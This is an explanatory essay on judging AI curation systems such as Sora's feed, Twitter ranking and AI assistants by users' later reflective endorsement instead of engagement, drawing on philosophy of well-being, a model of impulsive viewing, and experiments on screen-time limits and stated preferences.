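# Measuring Whether AI Curation Leaves People Better Off by Their Own Later Judgment

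## Curation, engagement and the question of later judgment

A curation system is software that selects or orders what a person sees. Examples include social media feeds, video and shopping recommenders, and AI assistants that pick and summarize sources. The companies behind them usually measure success by engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. Engagement shows what people did at the time, but not whether they would approve of it later, knowing its effects. There are reasons to give that later judgment more weight. It is harder to measure than clicks because the answer comes later and requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

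### The Sora promise

In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora, an app for making short AI-generated videos and scrolling through other people's. In the launch post *Sora 2*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a majority of users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. If they did not, OpenAI would make "significant changes", and if those failed, it would withdraw the service.

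Altman wanted users, rather than the company, to decide what counts as time well spent, and he wrote that someone who truly wanted to doomscroll and be angry would get help with that too. He did not say who counts as a user, which matters because people who dislike an app tend to leave it. A survey of those still active after six months would miss many of the dissatisfied.

The horizon, the time between an experience and the judgment of it, extends to half a year. Approval given that long afterward is retrospective endorsement, and here it applies to a whole period of use. A person might regret the evenings they spent watching videos even if they enjoyed nearly every one.

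Altman's comparison was with a life without Sora. This is the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the same person without the system or with a different one. The user has to imagine that life, and someone who would otherwise have spent those hours on TikTok may well answer differently from someone who would have slept. The comparison also concerns the app as a whole, so a good result would not have shown whether ordering the same videos differently would have served people better.

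The test must also set the share of users who have to agree that they are better off. A majority rule ignores how much each person gained or lost. If 60 users in 100 are better off by one point on some scale and the other 40 are worse off by three, the app passes, although users lose 0.6 points on average.

OpenAI opened the Sora app to the public, by invitation, on September 30, 2025, and announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close it. The first outside users were then six days short of the half-year they were supposed to look back on. The app shut down on April 26, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, so the company had about four weeks when it could have asked its earliest users about the full six months. It does not appear to have published any result. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), also promised periodic polls on users' wellbeing,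 but those alone would not have shown whether the app affected it.

OpenAI's stated reasons for the closure were about resources. A spokesperson cited focus and growing demand for computing power, and CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026) reports the company's statement that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Altman gave the same reason in his first interview afterwards, saying "It's always about compute," as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. Interest in the app had also been fading. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cites Appfigures data showing that new downloads fell 32% from November to December, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) puts the drop at 45% by January.

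OpenAI separately decided not to build Sora into ChatGPT, and Business Today's *“I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026) paraphrases Altman as saying that the feature could have encouraged addictive behavior. The headline of Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) gives compulsive scrolling as the reason for the Sora app's closure too, but her own summary attributes the closure to compute. Sora's closure is therefore not evidence of how the six-month test would have turned out. A later report, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, raises the possibility that Sora will return, though OpenAI may not renew the promise.

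### How a curation system ranks

Ranking usually takes four steps, the first of which is gathering candidates. A service may hold millions of items, too many to examine closely each time somebody opens the app, so the software uses quick rules to select a few hundred. It might select recent posts from accounts the person follows and items popular with people of similar habits, leaving out anything the service bans.

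A statistical model trained on past behavior then predicts how likely this user is to like each candidate item, to comment on it, and to watch it to the end. According to OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), the inputs for Sora could include the posts a user had liked, commented on or remixed, the accounts the user followed, a video's views and likes, and its creator's follower count. They could also include the user's ChatGPT history, unless the user had switched that off.

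Next the software combines the predictions into a single score, most simply as a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

Suppose a model predicts that a certain user has a 10% chance of liking a clip of two people quarreling and an 8% chance of commenting on it. For a cooking lesson, the chances are 20% for a like and 2% for a comment. If a comment counts ten times as much as a like, the quarrel scores 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 and the lesson 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. If the two responses count equally, the lesson scores higher, 0.22 to 0.18. The operator's choice of weights reverses the order even though the model's predictions are the same in both cases.

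Finally, the system sorts the items by score, often with small corrections so that one creator does not fill the screen. Whatever the user then does becomes data for the next round of training.

OpenAI said it had made choices of this sort, favoring posts from people the user knew and videos likely to inspire the user's own creations. The company also said in its launch announcement that it was not optimizing for time spent in the feed. Yet O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, described Sora as recommending videos based on what people had already engaged with. Both descriptions can be true, because a remix takes more deliberation than a view but is still behavior that the app records as it happens.

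The score could also include the probability that a user will endorse the item a month later, if the operator had enough answers to learn from. Much of the appeal of engagement is that it provides more data. A person who watches 100 videos a day generates about 18,000 views in six months but only one answer to Altman's question. Views are also recorded immediately, so engineers can test a new set of weights within a week. With a six-month question, each test would take half a year, and by then the feed, and probably the user's circumstances, would have changed.

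Engagement also brings in money, because a service that sells advertising has more to sell when people stay longer. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract elsewhere. OpenAI had blamed many of the problems of other apps on ways of making money that conflict with users' wellbeing. At launch, its only plan for making money from Sora was to charge for extra video generation when demand exceeded computing capacity. For as long as it held, that plan would have weakened the link between revenue and scrolling.

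### Assistants as curators

An AI assistant does much of the same curation, but less visibly. When someone asks for the week's news on a subject, the assistant retrieves some pages and passes over others, selects facts from each, and writes a few paragraphs, perhaps with a suggestion about what to ask next. It chooses among pages, facts or products, and gives one answer instead of a ranked list.

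Feeds and search results provide more evidence of what people prefer than AI summaries do. A person scrolling a feed can skip the third item and stop at the fourth, and a page of search results offers several links side by side, so a record of their choices contains some information about which options they preferred. The reader of a summary sees neither the pages the assistant discarded nor the other summaries it might have written. If that reader gives a thumbs-up, the developer learns that the answer satisfied them, but very little about whether a different selection would have served them better.

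The commercial incentive to increase engagement may also grow. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing advertisements alongside conversations in the free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT. Feeds and assistants already overlap, since Sora's users could instruct its recommender in ordinary language through a system OpenAI built on its existing language models.

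### Preferences, comparisons and effect sizes

A momentary preference is what a person wants or chooses at the moment of use, while a reflective preference is what they want after informed and unhurried thought. Constantin recounts, for example, that Altman made himself learn TikTok while OpenAI was building Sora, scrolled for three hours one Saturday, and then deleted the app. With each swipe, he showed a momentary preference for one more video. The deletion is better evidence of his reflective preference, although he also made that choice at a particular moment, and people sometimes reinstall apps they have deleted.

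Altman's case cannot show what TikTok did to him, because there is no record of how he would have fared without it. Comparing heavy users with light users does not solve the problem either, since lonely people may scroll more and also report less satisfaction with life, even if scrolling does no harm. Random assignment does solve it. Suppose a researcher flips a coin for each of 2,000 users of an app to decide whether that person keeps it or gives it up for a month. Loneliness, age and everything else will be spread about equally over the two groups, apart from chance differences, so any gap in their later answers larger than chance would explain is an effect of the app. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration*, on ChatGPT and emotional wellbeing, therefore combines platform data on natural behavior with controlled studies of cause and effect.

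Random assignment can measure the average effect on a group but not the effect on each member, a limit that bears directly on Altman's promise. Suppose 60% of those who keep an app are satisfied with their lives, against 50% of those who give it up. The app has raised satisfaction by ten percentage points. The share of people it made satisfied could be as low as 10%, with nobody made dissatisfied, or as high as 50%, with another 40% made dissatisfied, and the experiment alone cannot show where in that range the true figure lies. A survey can ask all users whether the app has left them better off and count the majority, but each user has to imagine life without the app, whereas an experiment compares people who actually kept it with people who actually gave it up.

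Studies in this field also use different scales, from five-point ratings to long questionnaires, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far answers in a group typically fall from the average. If people rate their lives from 0 to 10 with an SD of 2, and those who gave up an app end up 0.2 points higher on average, the effect is 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, while an effect of 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD at the 5% significance threshold, a researcher needs nearly 1,600 people in each group. An effect of that size may still matter when hundreds of millions of people use the service, and the average may include a large effect on a few of them.

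Researchers have several alternatives to engagement. They can ask people in advance what they want to be shown, their stated preference, and compare the answers with what those people click. In retrospective surveys, they ask people minutes or months later whether an item or a period of use was worth it. In a deactivation experiment, randomly chosen users give up a service for a time and researchers compare them with users who keep it. These studies often also record willingness to accept, the smallest payment a person would take to give up the service for a set time. Bridging-based ranking favors items approved by people who usually disagree with each other, on the theory that such approval is better evidence of quality than approval from people who usually agree. Assistants complicate all of these methods, because a system that talks with someone every day may change what that person wants,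 a preference shift, before anyone asks for their judgment.

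## What gives a later judgment its authority

People looking back on time they gave to an app or a course may be judging whether the time was well spent, whether their lives are better, or whether they are closer to the person they want to be, and these judgments can easily differ.

Suppose Maria spends four evenings a week on a hard Finnish course one winter, and one other evening watching funny videos. By spring she thinks the videos were time well spent, because she was worn out, laughed for two hours and slept well. But they didn't improve her life or bring her closer to being someone who can talk to her husband's family in their own language. The course did bring her closer to that, but the teacher was poor, so she thinks she could have learned as much in half the hours. Her life is also slightly worse for now, because she fell behind at work and lost touch with two friends. A recommender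 trained only on answers about time well spent would offer her more comedy and fewer courses, while one trained only on answers about the person she wants to be might never offer comedy.

Each question requires a different comparison. Maria compares the evening with other ways she could have spent it. To say whether the course improved her life, she has to imagine the whole winter without it, the kind of counterfactual Altman put to Sora's users. To say whether she is closer to the person she wants to be, she compares herself with an ideal, which may have changed since the autumn.

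### The argument for looking back

Any of these answers may contradict what Maria chose at the time. The case for siding with the later answer has four premises:

1. The later person knows how things turned out.
2. The later person is free of the pull of the moment.
3. The later person is still the same person, so the verdict is theirs to give.
4. The experience under judgment did not itself produce the verdict.

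A knowledgeable, calm person could judge anybody's winter well. Maria has a standing that her doctor lacks because she is the same person who lived through the winter she is judging. The last premise excludes approval that a system wins by changing the person who gives it, a problem that needs separate treatment.

### Knowing how things turned out

People often want things out of ignorance or confusion. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, argues that wanting something is a poor reason to call it good for a person who, knowing more, would wish they had never sought it. Railton imagines a person, A, and an idealized version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances and reasons without error. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want in A's actual situation. In Railton's example, Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill, craves milk. He is dehydrated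 without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear fluids, however distasteful he finds them. Richard Brandt, whose *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) influenced Railton, used a related test, on which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

Railton asks what A+ would want for A, because what A+ wants for himself may be different. A+ has no use for more information, but may well want A to seek it. Similarly, a fluent speaker has no use for a beginner's lesson that was excellent for her two years ago. A survey should ask whether she would choose the lesson for herself as she was then, because asking whether she would like to see it again will get the wrong answer.

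Real people fall well short of A+. Maria knows how her winter went but not how it would have gone had she chosen differently. She also knows things that nobody could have foreseen. If her husband's family moved to Canada in March and took up English, she might call the course a waste, even though enrolling was sensible. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that even a fully informed self could not want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want, so its advice can draw only on information that it could reliably convey to me. A similar limit seems fair for curation systems. Regret is weak evidence against the software that chose an item if it depends on unforeseeable news, but much stronger evidence if most earlier viewers also reported it. Across many users, luck of this kind should largely cancel out.

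In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) doubts that anyone could have the knowledge that A+ needs. To compare two lives, the ideal judge must know how each feels to live, and some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, someone who remembers years of constant messaging cannot find out how life feels to a person who has never known it. If the judge samples the lives one after another, memories of the first change how the second feels. Wiping the judge's memory between lives and restoring it at the end would avoid that, but it is doubtful that one mind could then hold all the recollections at once and still appreciate each life as the person living it did.

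How much this matters depends on whether the ideal judge detects what is good or makes it good. Railton takes the first view. He holds that facts about Lonnie's body explain why Lonnie-Plus would choose clear fluids, not the other way round. *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's paper, quotes a passage that attributes the second view to most philosophers who appeal to ideal judges. On either view, a real person's survey answer is only evidence, which researchers can weigh alongside other evidence, such as how the person slept or whether they passed the exam.

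### Calm, and whether a consistent self lies beneath it

The economist Richard Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from dinner guests who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tell the story in *Nudge* (2008), a book about steering people by changing how options appear while leaving every option open. They consider a nudge good if it makes choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, the economist Sugden (2016) accepts that removing the bowl met this standard, because the guests apparently wished they could resist the cashews even as they ate them.

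In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) argues that people's own judgment of whether they are better off is a good standard in some cases. It works well for a heart patient who wants to take his pills and is glad of text reminders, and for a smoker who wants to quit and does so after seeing graphic warnings. It works less well for Mary, who is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan and is content with it. She would have been equally content if the default had been an expensive plan with wider coverage. Sunstein concedes that her approval cannot show which plan is better for her, so someone has to assess her welfare directly. He still thinks the standard is useful because it rules out anything she would dislike afterwards.

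Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people see themselves as losing to temptation. Sunstein asked about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% agreed that they did. In his reply, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) objects that the question covered any issue, large or small, in any part of life, and opened by telling people that many others believe they have one. He would rather count people who use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers who wanted a break used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. That figure is probably an underestimate, since gamblers have to resist temptation long enough to press the button.

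People do not always favor restraint when they are calm. Sugden imagines Jane, who is overweight and usually picks cream cake over fruit, filling in a questionnaire with no cake nearby. She might answer that she has resolved to eat less cake but does not believe in being obsessive about resolutions. If she endorses her lapses while calm, we cannot say that eating the cake goes against her own judgment.

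Calm also may not uncover a stable set of preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen had workers choose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Choosing a week ahead did not stop their current hunger from influencing them. Judgments about a whole life have a similar weakness, because people give extra weight to whatever has their attention. Someone who has just read an article on phone addiction may judge her year of scrolling more harshly than she would have the day before.

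Thaler and Sunstein try to avoid such distortions by asking what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this idea on Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with an imagined SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but flawless reasoning, memory and willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not determine which he should choose. If they don't, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is in front, and his choices vary with the display just as Joe's do. Removing Joe's errors would then reveal no hidden preference between cake and fruit.

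Infante and colleagues accept that some choices have a right answer. A household that pays a higher price for the same electricity has made a mistake. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the wider project by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and doesn't require assuming a perfect reasoner inside them. But consistency alone often doesn't determine which attitude should change. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues cite, students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. A consistent person would value the mug at a single figure, but the need for consistency doesn't determine whether that should be the higher or the lower one.

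This weakens the case for later judgment but doesn't defeat it. A researcher can ask the same people more than once, in different moods and with different wordings, then rely on the judgments that stay the same and treat the rest as undecided. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed much the same rule for choices.

### Being the same person

Maria in spring is legally the same person who enrolled in the autumn, but she can speak for her earlier self about how she spent her winter evenings only if she still cares about enough of the same things. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, the commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values, and gathers evidence that all of these can change. Adolescents, for example, respond more strongly to novelty and the approval of their peers, while older people care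 more about emotionally meaningful relationships. A woman of 60 who regrets the hours she spent on her classmates' posts at 16 knows more than she did then, but she may also be applying the priorities of a 60-year-old.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection to full-information accounts in 1995. She argued that how people take in facts depends on their temperament and attachments, so anyone able to absorb everything about every life open to them would have become a very different person. The original person could reasonably ask why that other person's preferences should count as advice. Ordinary experience raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the years that teach people how things turned out often change them too.

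*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) offers a way to tell which desires a person endorses. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them but does not want to take the drug. If he also wanted the craving to move him to act, he would have a second-order volition. An unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want that desire to govern what he does, and if he acts on it anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him.

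Frankfurt distinguishes desires by their level, not by when people have them. His unwilling addict disapproves of taking the drug even while he takes it. Similarly, an app could ask people who are scrolling at midnight whether they want to be someone who does that. They would lack the hindsight they might have if asked later, but they would also have had less time to change.

Second-level approval also has limits, as Frankfurt's willing addict shows. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe him as delighted with his addiction, though he would want the drug whatever he thought of it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that the willing addict acts freely but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on. Similarly, two heavy users of an app might both say a month later that they are glad of the time they spend on it, even though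 one would have cut down if she had disapproved and the other would have carried on regardless. Their survey answers would be the same, so a researcher would have to check whether people who come to disapprove of their use actually reduce it.

The Pomona College notes also raise the questions of why anyone should stop at the second order and whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants. Someone whose parents taught her that idleness is shameful may wish she did not enjoy comedy, and may be better off without that wish. Frankfurt later tried to stop the regress with the idea of wholeheartedness, which Greenspan discusses. A person wholeheartedly endorses a desire when she has no remaining conflict about whether to have it. A researcher could look for signs of wholeheartedness by asking people how torn they feel about a desire as well as whether they approve of it.

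### Which horizon should count

Nadia, a law student, is a week away from an exam when an app recommends a video about restoring wooden boats. She watches similar videos until four in the morning. The next day she is delighted that she stayed up. A year later she regrets it, because she failed the exam and had to repeat the year. Ten years after that night, she repairs boats for a living, traces her trade to those videos, and is again glad that she watched them.

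No verdict is final, even though the latest one draws on the most information, so the simple rule of trusting the latest verdict gives no lasting answer. Nadia may think differently at 45 if the work ruins her back. By the tenth year the videos are also one cause among hundreds, and she now approves because of a love of boats that began with the night she is judging. Full-information accounts do not resolve these problems either. Railton defines what is good for a person at a given time by their interests at that time, and he sets aside how interests evolve.

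A more useful question is why the verdict changed. During the first year Nadia learned what she had lost because of that night, and she still wanted to be a lawyer. She was applying the same standards to more facts, so her regret corrects her first approval. Over the next nine years her standards changed too. Her final approval is sincere, but it does not show that she was wrong to feel regret at 24. Verdicts can also change without new facts or new values. In an example of Sunstein's that Sugden extends, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses how much he has to lose by refusing. Shortly before surgery he looks at a website that frames the choice the opposite way, and he may now wish he had refused. Coming later does not by itself give his second judgment more authority than his first.

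A sensible horizon is therefore long enough for the main effects to appear, but short enough that other events and changed values have not obscured them. A day or a week may be enough to judge whether an evening was well spent. Whether life is better may take months to judge, and whether someone is closer to the person they want to be may take years, when it is much harder to tell what the system contributed. Some harms arrive too late for any of these horizons. Sugden discusses Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for many years, believes throughout that he is eating sensibly, and then has a heart attack. He would have approved of his diet at any point before the heart attack. Early verdicts like his need checking against what happened to other people who ate the same way for longer.

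For an app's operator, Nadia's regret after a year may matter more than her approval after ten, even though the approval is the judgment she now acts on. One good outcome does not justify the recommendation, because if the app shows boat videos to 1,000 students in the week before their exams, perhaps two or three will find a trade and a hundred will lose sleep and marks.

Nadia gives all three verdicts after the night is over, and none records how much she enjoyed it. According to hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham, pleasure is good for a person when they feel it, and later regret cannot cancel that good. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about a two-year-old whose parent limits the chocolate: the parent may be right, but the child's wish is not a mistake, because the pleasure is real. A score based only on later verdicts could give no credit to harmless fun that people have forgotten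 by the weekend.

Momentary enjoyment can be valuable in itself without outweighing everything else. Maria gave up almost nothing for her two hours of laughter, while Nadia's night has to be weighed against a lost year. Neither woman can easily judge afterwards how much pleasure she had, because once she is calm enough to resist the pull of the moment, she no longer feels the pleasure and may misremember it. Researchers who want to count enjoyment therefore have to record it as it happens.

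## How momentary choices differ from preferences stated in advance

What people click often differs from what they say they want to be shown. Researchers have compared the two for phone use, tweets, news articles, films and short videos. A theoretical model helps explain why they differ, and why more use is sometimes a good sign and sometimes a bad one.

### A model with two systems in control

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love the chips or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the eating alone. A platform operator that sees only how long people stay has the same problem, even if it wants only to make its users better off.

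In the model, a user views items one at a time, and two systems share control over whether the user continues. The impulsive system reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If not, the deliberate system looks ahead and decides whether staying is worthwhile. The deliberate system also decides whether to open the app, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones.

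Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate system while it still wants more.
- *W* is what the user would gain by spending the time of one item on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate system still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

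In a run driven by impulse alone, the first item is certain, a second follows with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*). That is 2 items when *p* is 0.5 and 10 when *p* is 0.9. The average length depends only on *p*, so the run is just as long on average when each item is worth less to the user than going to bed. If the run starts with the last item the user wanted, the unwanted part averages *p*/(1 − *p*) items, which is one when *p* is 0.5 and nine when *p* is 0.9.

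A whole session consists of the wanted items, 1/(1 − *q*) on average, followed by the unwanted ones:

expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Omar, a hypothetical viewer, watches short clips at night. Each clip he wants is worth 3 to him, and the alternative is worth 1. If *q* is 0.8, he wants five clips on average and gains 2 from each, or 10 in all. If *p* is 0.5, he watches six clips, one of them unwanted, and his net gain is 9. If *p* is 0.9, he watches 14, nine of them unwanted, and his net gain is 1. An operator that compared the two feeds by session length would choose the second, which more than doubles his viewing but removes almost all of the benefit.

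Once *p* passes 10/11, or about 0.91, a visit would leave Omar worse off. He foresees this and stops opening the app. Until then, every rise in *p* lengthens his sessions, so the operator would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. His viewing peaks just before he quits, when his visits give him no net benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

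### When longer use is a good sign

Omar would also watch 14 clips on average if *p* stayed at 0.5 and *q* rose to about 0.92. He would then want 13 of them, and the session would be worth 25 to him instead of 1. The operator cannot tell from the length of his sessions which of the two feeds it is running.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that an operator who maximizes session length will give users close to the best available result if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is of roughly equal value. The equal-value condition matters even when impulse plays no part. For example, one clear video on mending a tap might be worth 6 to a viewer, who then needs no other, while a padded series of five videos teaches the same thing and is worth 1.5 per video. If her time is worth 1 per video, the single video leaves her 5 better off and the series only 2.5, although she spends five times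 as long watching the series.

Moreish content can also be good for people. Clips that grip viewers are often more enjoyable on reflection too, and up to a point the added value can outweigh the harm of watching a few too many. An operator therefore has to find out what its own content is like, and Kleinberg and colleagues propose several ways to do this. One is to ask people after a session how satisfied they were and compare their answers with how long they stayed. At *p* = 0.5, Omar's longer sessions are on average better for him, however long they get. At *p* = 0.9, his average gain is highest for sessions of nine clips, and a session of 30 leaves him worse off than if he had never opened the app.

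An operator could also insert a reminder to take a break. People who still want more will carry on, while those continuing on impulse get a chance to stop, so a large fall in viewing suggests that the content is moreish. The operator can also track how many people open the app. If sessions grow longer while that number falls, the operator should suspect that it has raised *p* and not *v*.

The model assumes that the deliberate system has settled preferences, which Infante and colleagues gave reasons to doubt. It also assumes that people know how long they will stay, and that watching tonight does not affect how much they want to watch tomorrow. A large experiment tested the last two assumptions and measured the overrun.

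### The limits people set for themselves

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram ads. The participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and people who reached a limit usually could not override it immediately. Such a limit is a kind of preference stated in advance, but it also restricts what the person can do later.

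Of the participants who could set limits, 78% set ones tight enough to restrict them and were still using them in the final weeks, though nobody paid them to do so. Over 12 weeks, everyone who could set limits spent an average of 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on the six kinds of app than the control group. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. They would have had no reason to pay for it if they had expected to stop when they meant to.

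Allcott and colleagues separately tested whether use is habit-forming. For three weeks, another randomly selected group of participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and they used the apps 56 minutes a day less, a 39% reduction. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that overuse on one day also tends to raise use on later days. Allcott and colleagues combined this effect with that of the limits in an economic model, and estimated that without self-control problems people would have used the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction and about twice what the limits alone produced.

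The 31% estimate therefore depends partly on the model's assumptions, such as that habits fade at a steady rate. The model also assumes that the limits removed all self-control problems. This is a cautious assumption, and most of the alternatives that Allcott and colleagues tried gave a larger share. On the other hand, the researchers' surveys guided people through setting limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal, which probably had more effect than a limit feature buried in a settings menu would have had.

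In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same data, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) show that the effect varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. People can also overuse an app and still benefit greatly from it overall, as Omar did at lower values of *p*. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at roughly $20 billion a year across American social media users, while the estimates they cite for the value of a single platform to its users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. All of these findings describe the apps of 2020, at the start of the pandemic and before most of them had short video feeds.

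When asked to predict their use over the next three weeks, people in the control group guessed too low by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use. The error was small but in the same direction every time, so the assumption that people know how long they will stay may not quite hold. Omar foresees his overrun, so on average he never loses by opening the app, but someone who underestimates their own overrun might keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

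### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

A time limit on an app shows how much a person wants to use it, but not which posts they want to see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with its users' stated preferences in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users. The researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter.

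Participants wanted the tweets the algorithm had chosen only slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 SD, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed. The tweets the algorithm chose were also angrier than the latest ones, by 0.47 SD, and more hostile toward political opponents, by 0.24 SD, and they left readers feeling worse about the other political side.

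Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the 20 or so tweets each person had judged, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry and partisan than Twitter's, and fewer of its tweets were hostile to a political group. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

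This drawback may be avoidable. Each person had only three possible answers for 20 tweets, so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties by whether a tweet was hostile, instead of at random, the feed contained far less hostility and did not tilt further toward the reader's own side. It still matched stated preferences equally well, because the change only reordered tweets that the person had rated the same. But the feed was simulated and nobody scrolled through it, so experiments that alter live feeds to reduce hostility offer a more direct test. The pool of tweets was also small, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

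The audit describes an algorithm that is no longer in use, but a later study of X found a similar conflict with a different method. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users in the autumn of 2024 about their general values, such as tradition or care for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to them. Posts from the accounts users followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among those posts, however, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that ran against the user's values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was clear for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study Republicans had a slight match.

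Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted what agreed with their values, but Democrats in particular often replied to posts that did not. Replies made up under 7% of the recorded engagement, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and it would not account for all unwanted content, since many people watch things they regret without replying.

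### Recommending what people would ideally read

Unlike the two Twitter studies, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) changed what people saw, though only for one news article per person. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they would actually want to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal preferences. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 articles by how likely they were to read each one now or save it for later. Each participant then received a recommendation for one of ten other articles, chosen by predicted actual preference, predicted ideal preference or at random.

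Actual and ideal preferences often pointed to the same article, which leaves nothing to compare. The main results therefore cover the 2,504 people for whom the two would have differed:

| Outcome | Chosen by actual preference | Chosen by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
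| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

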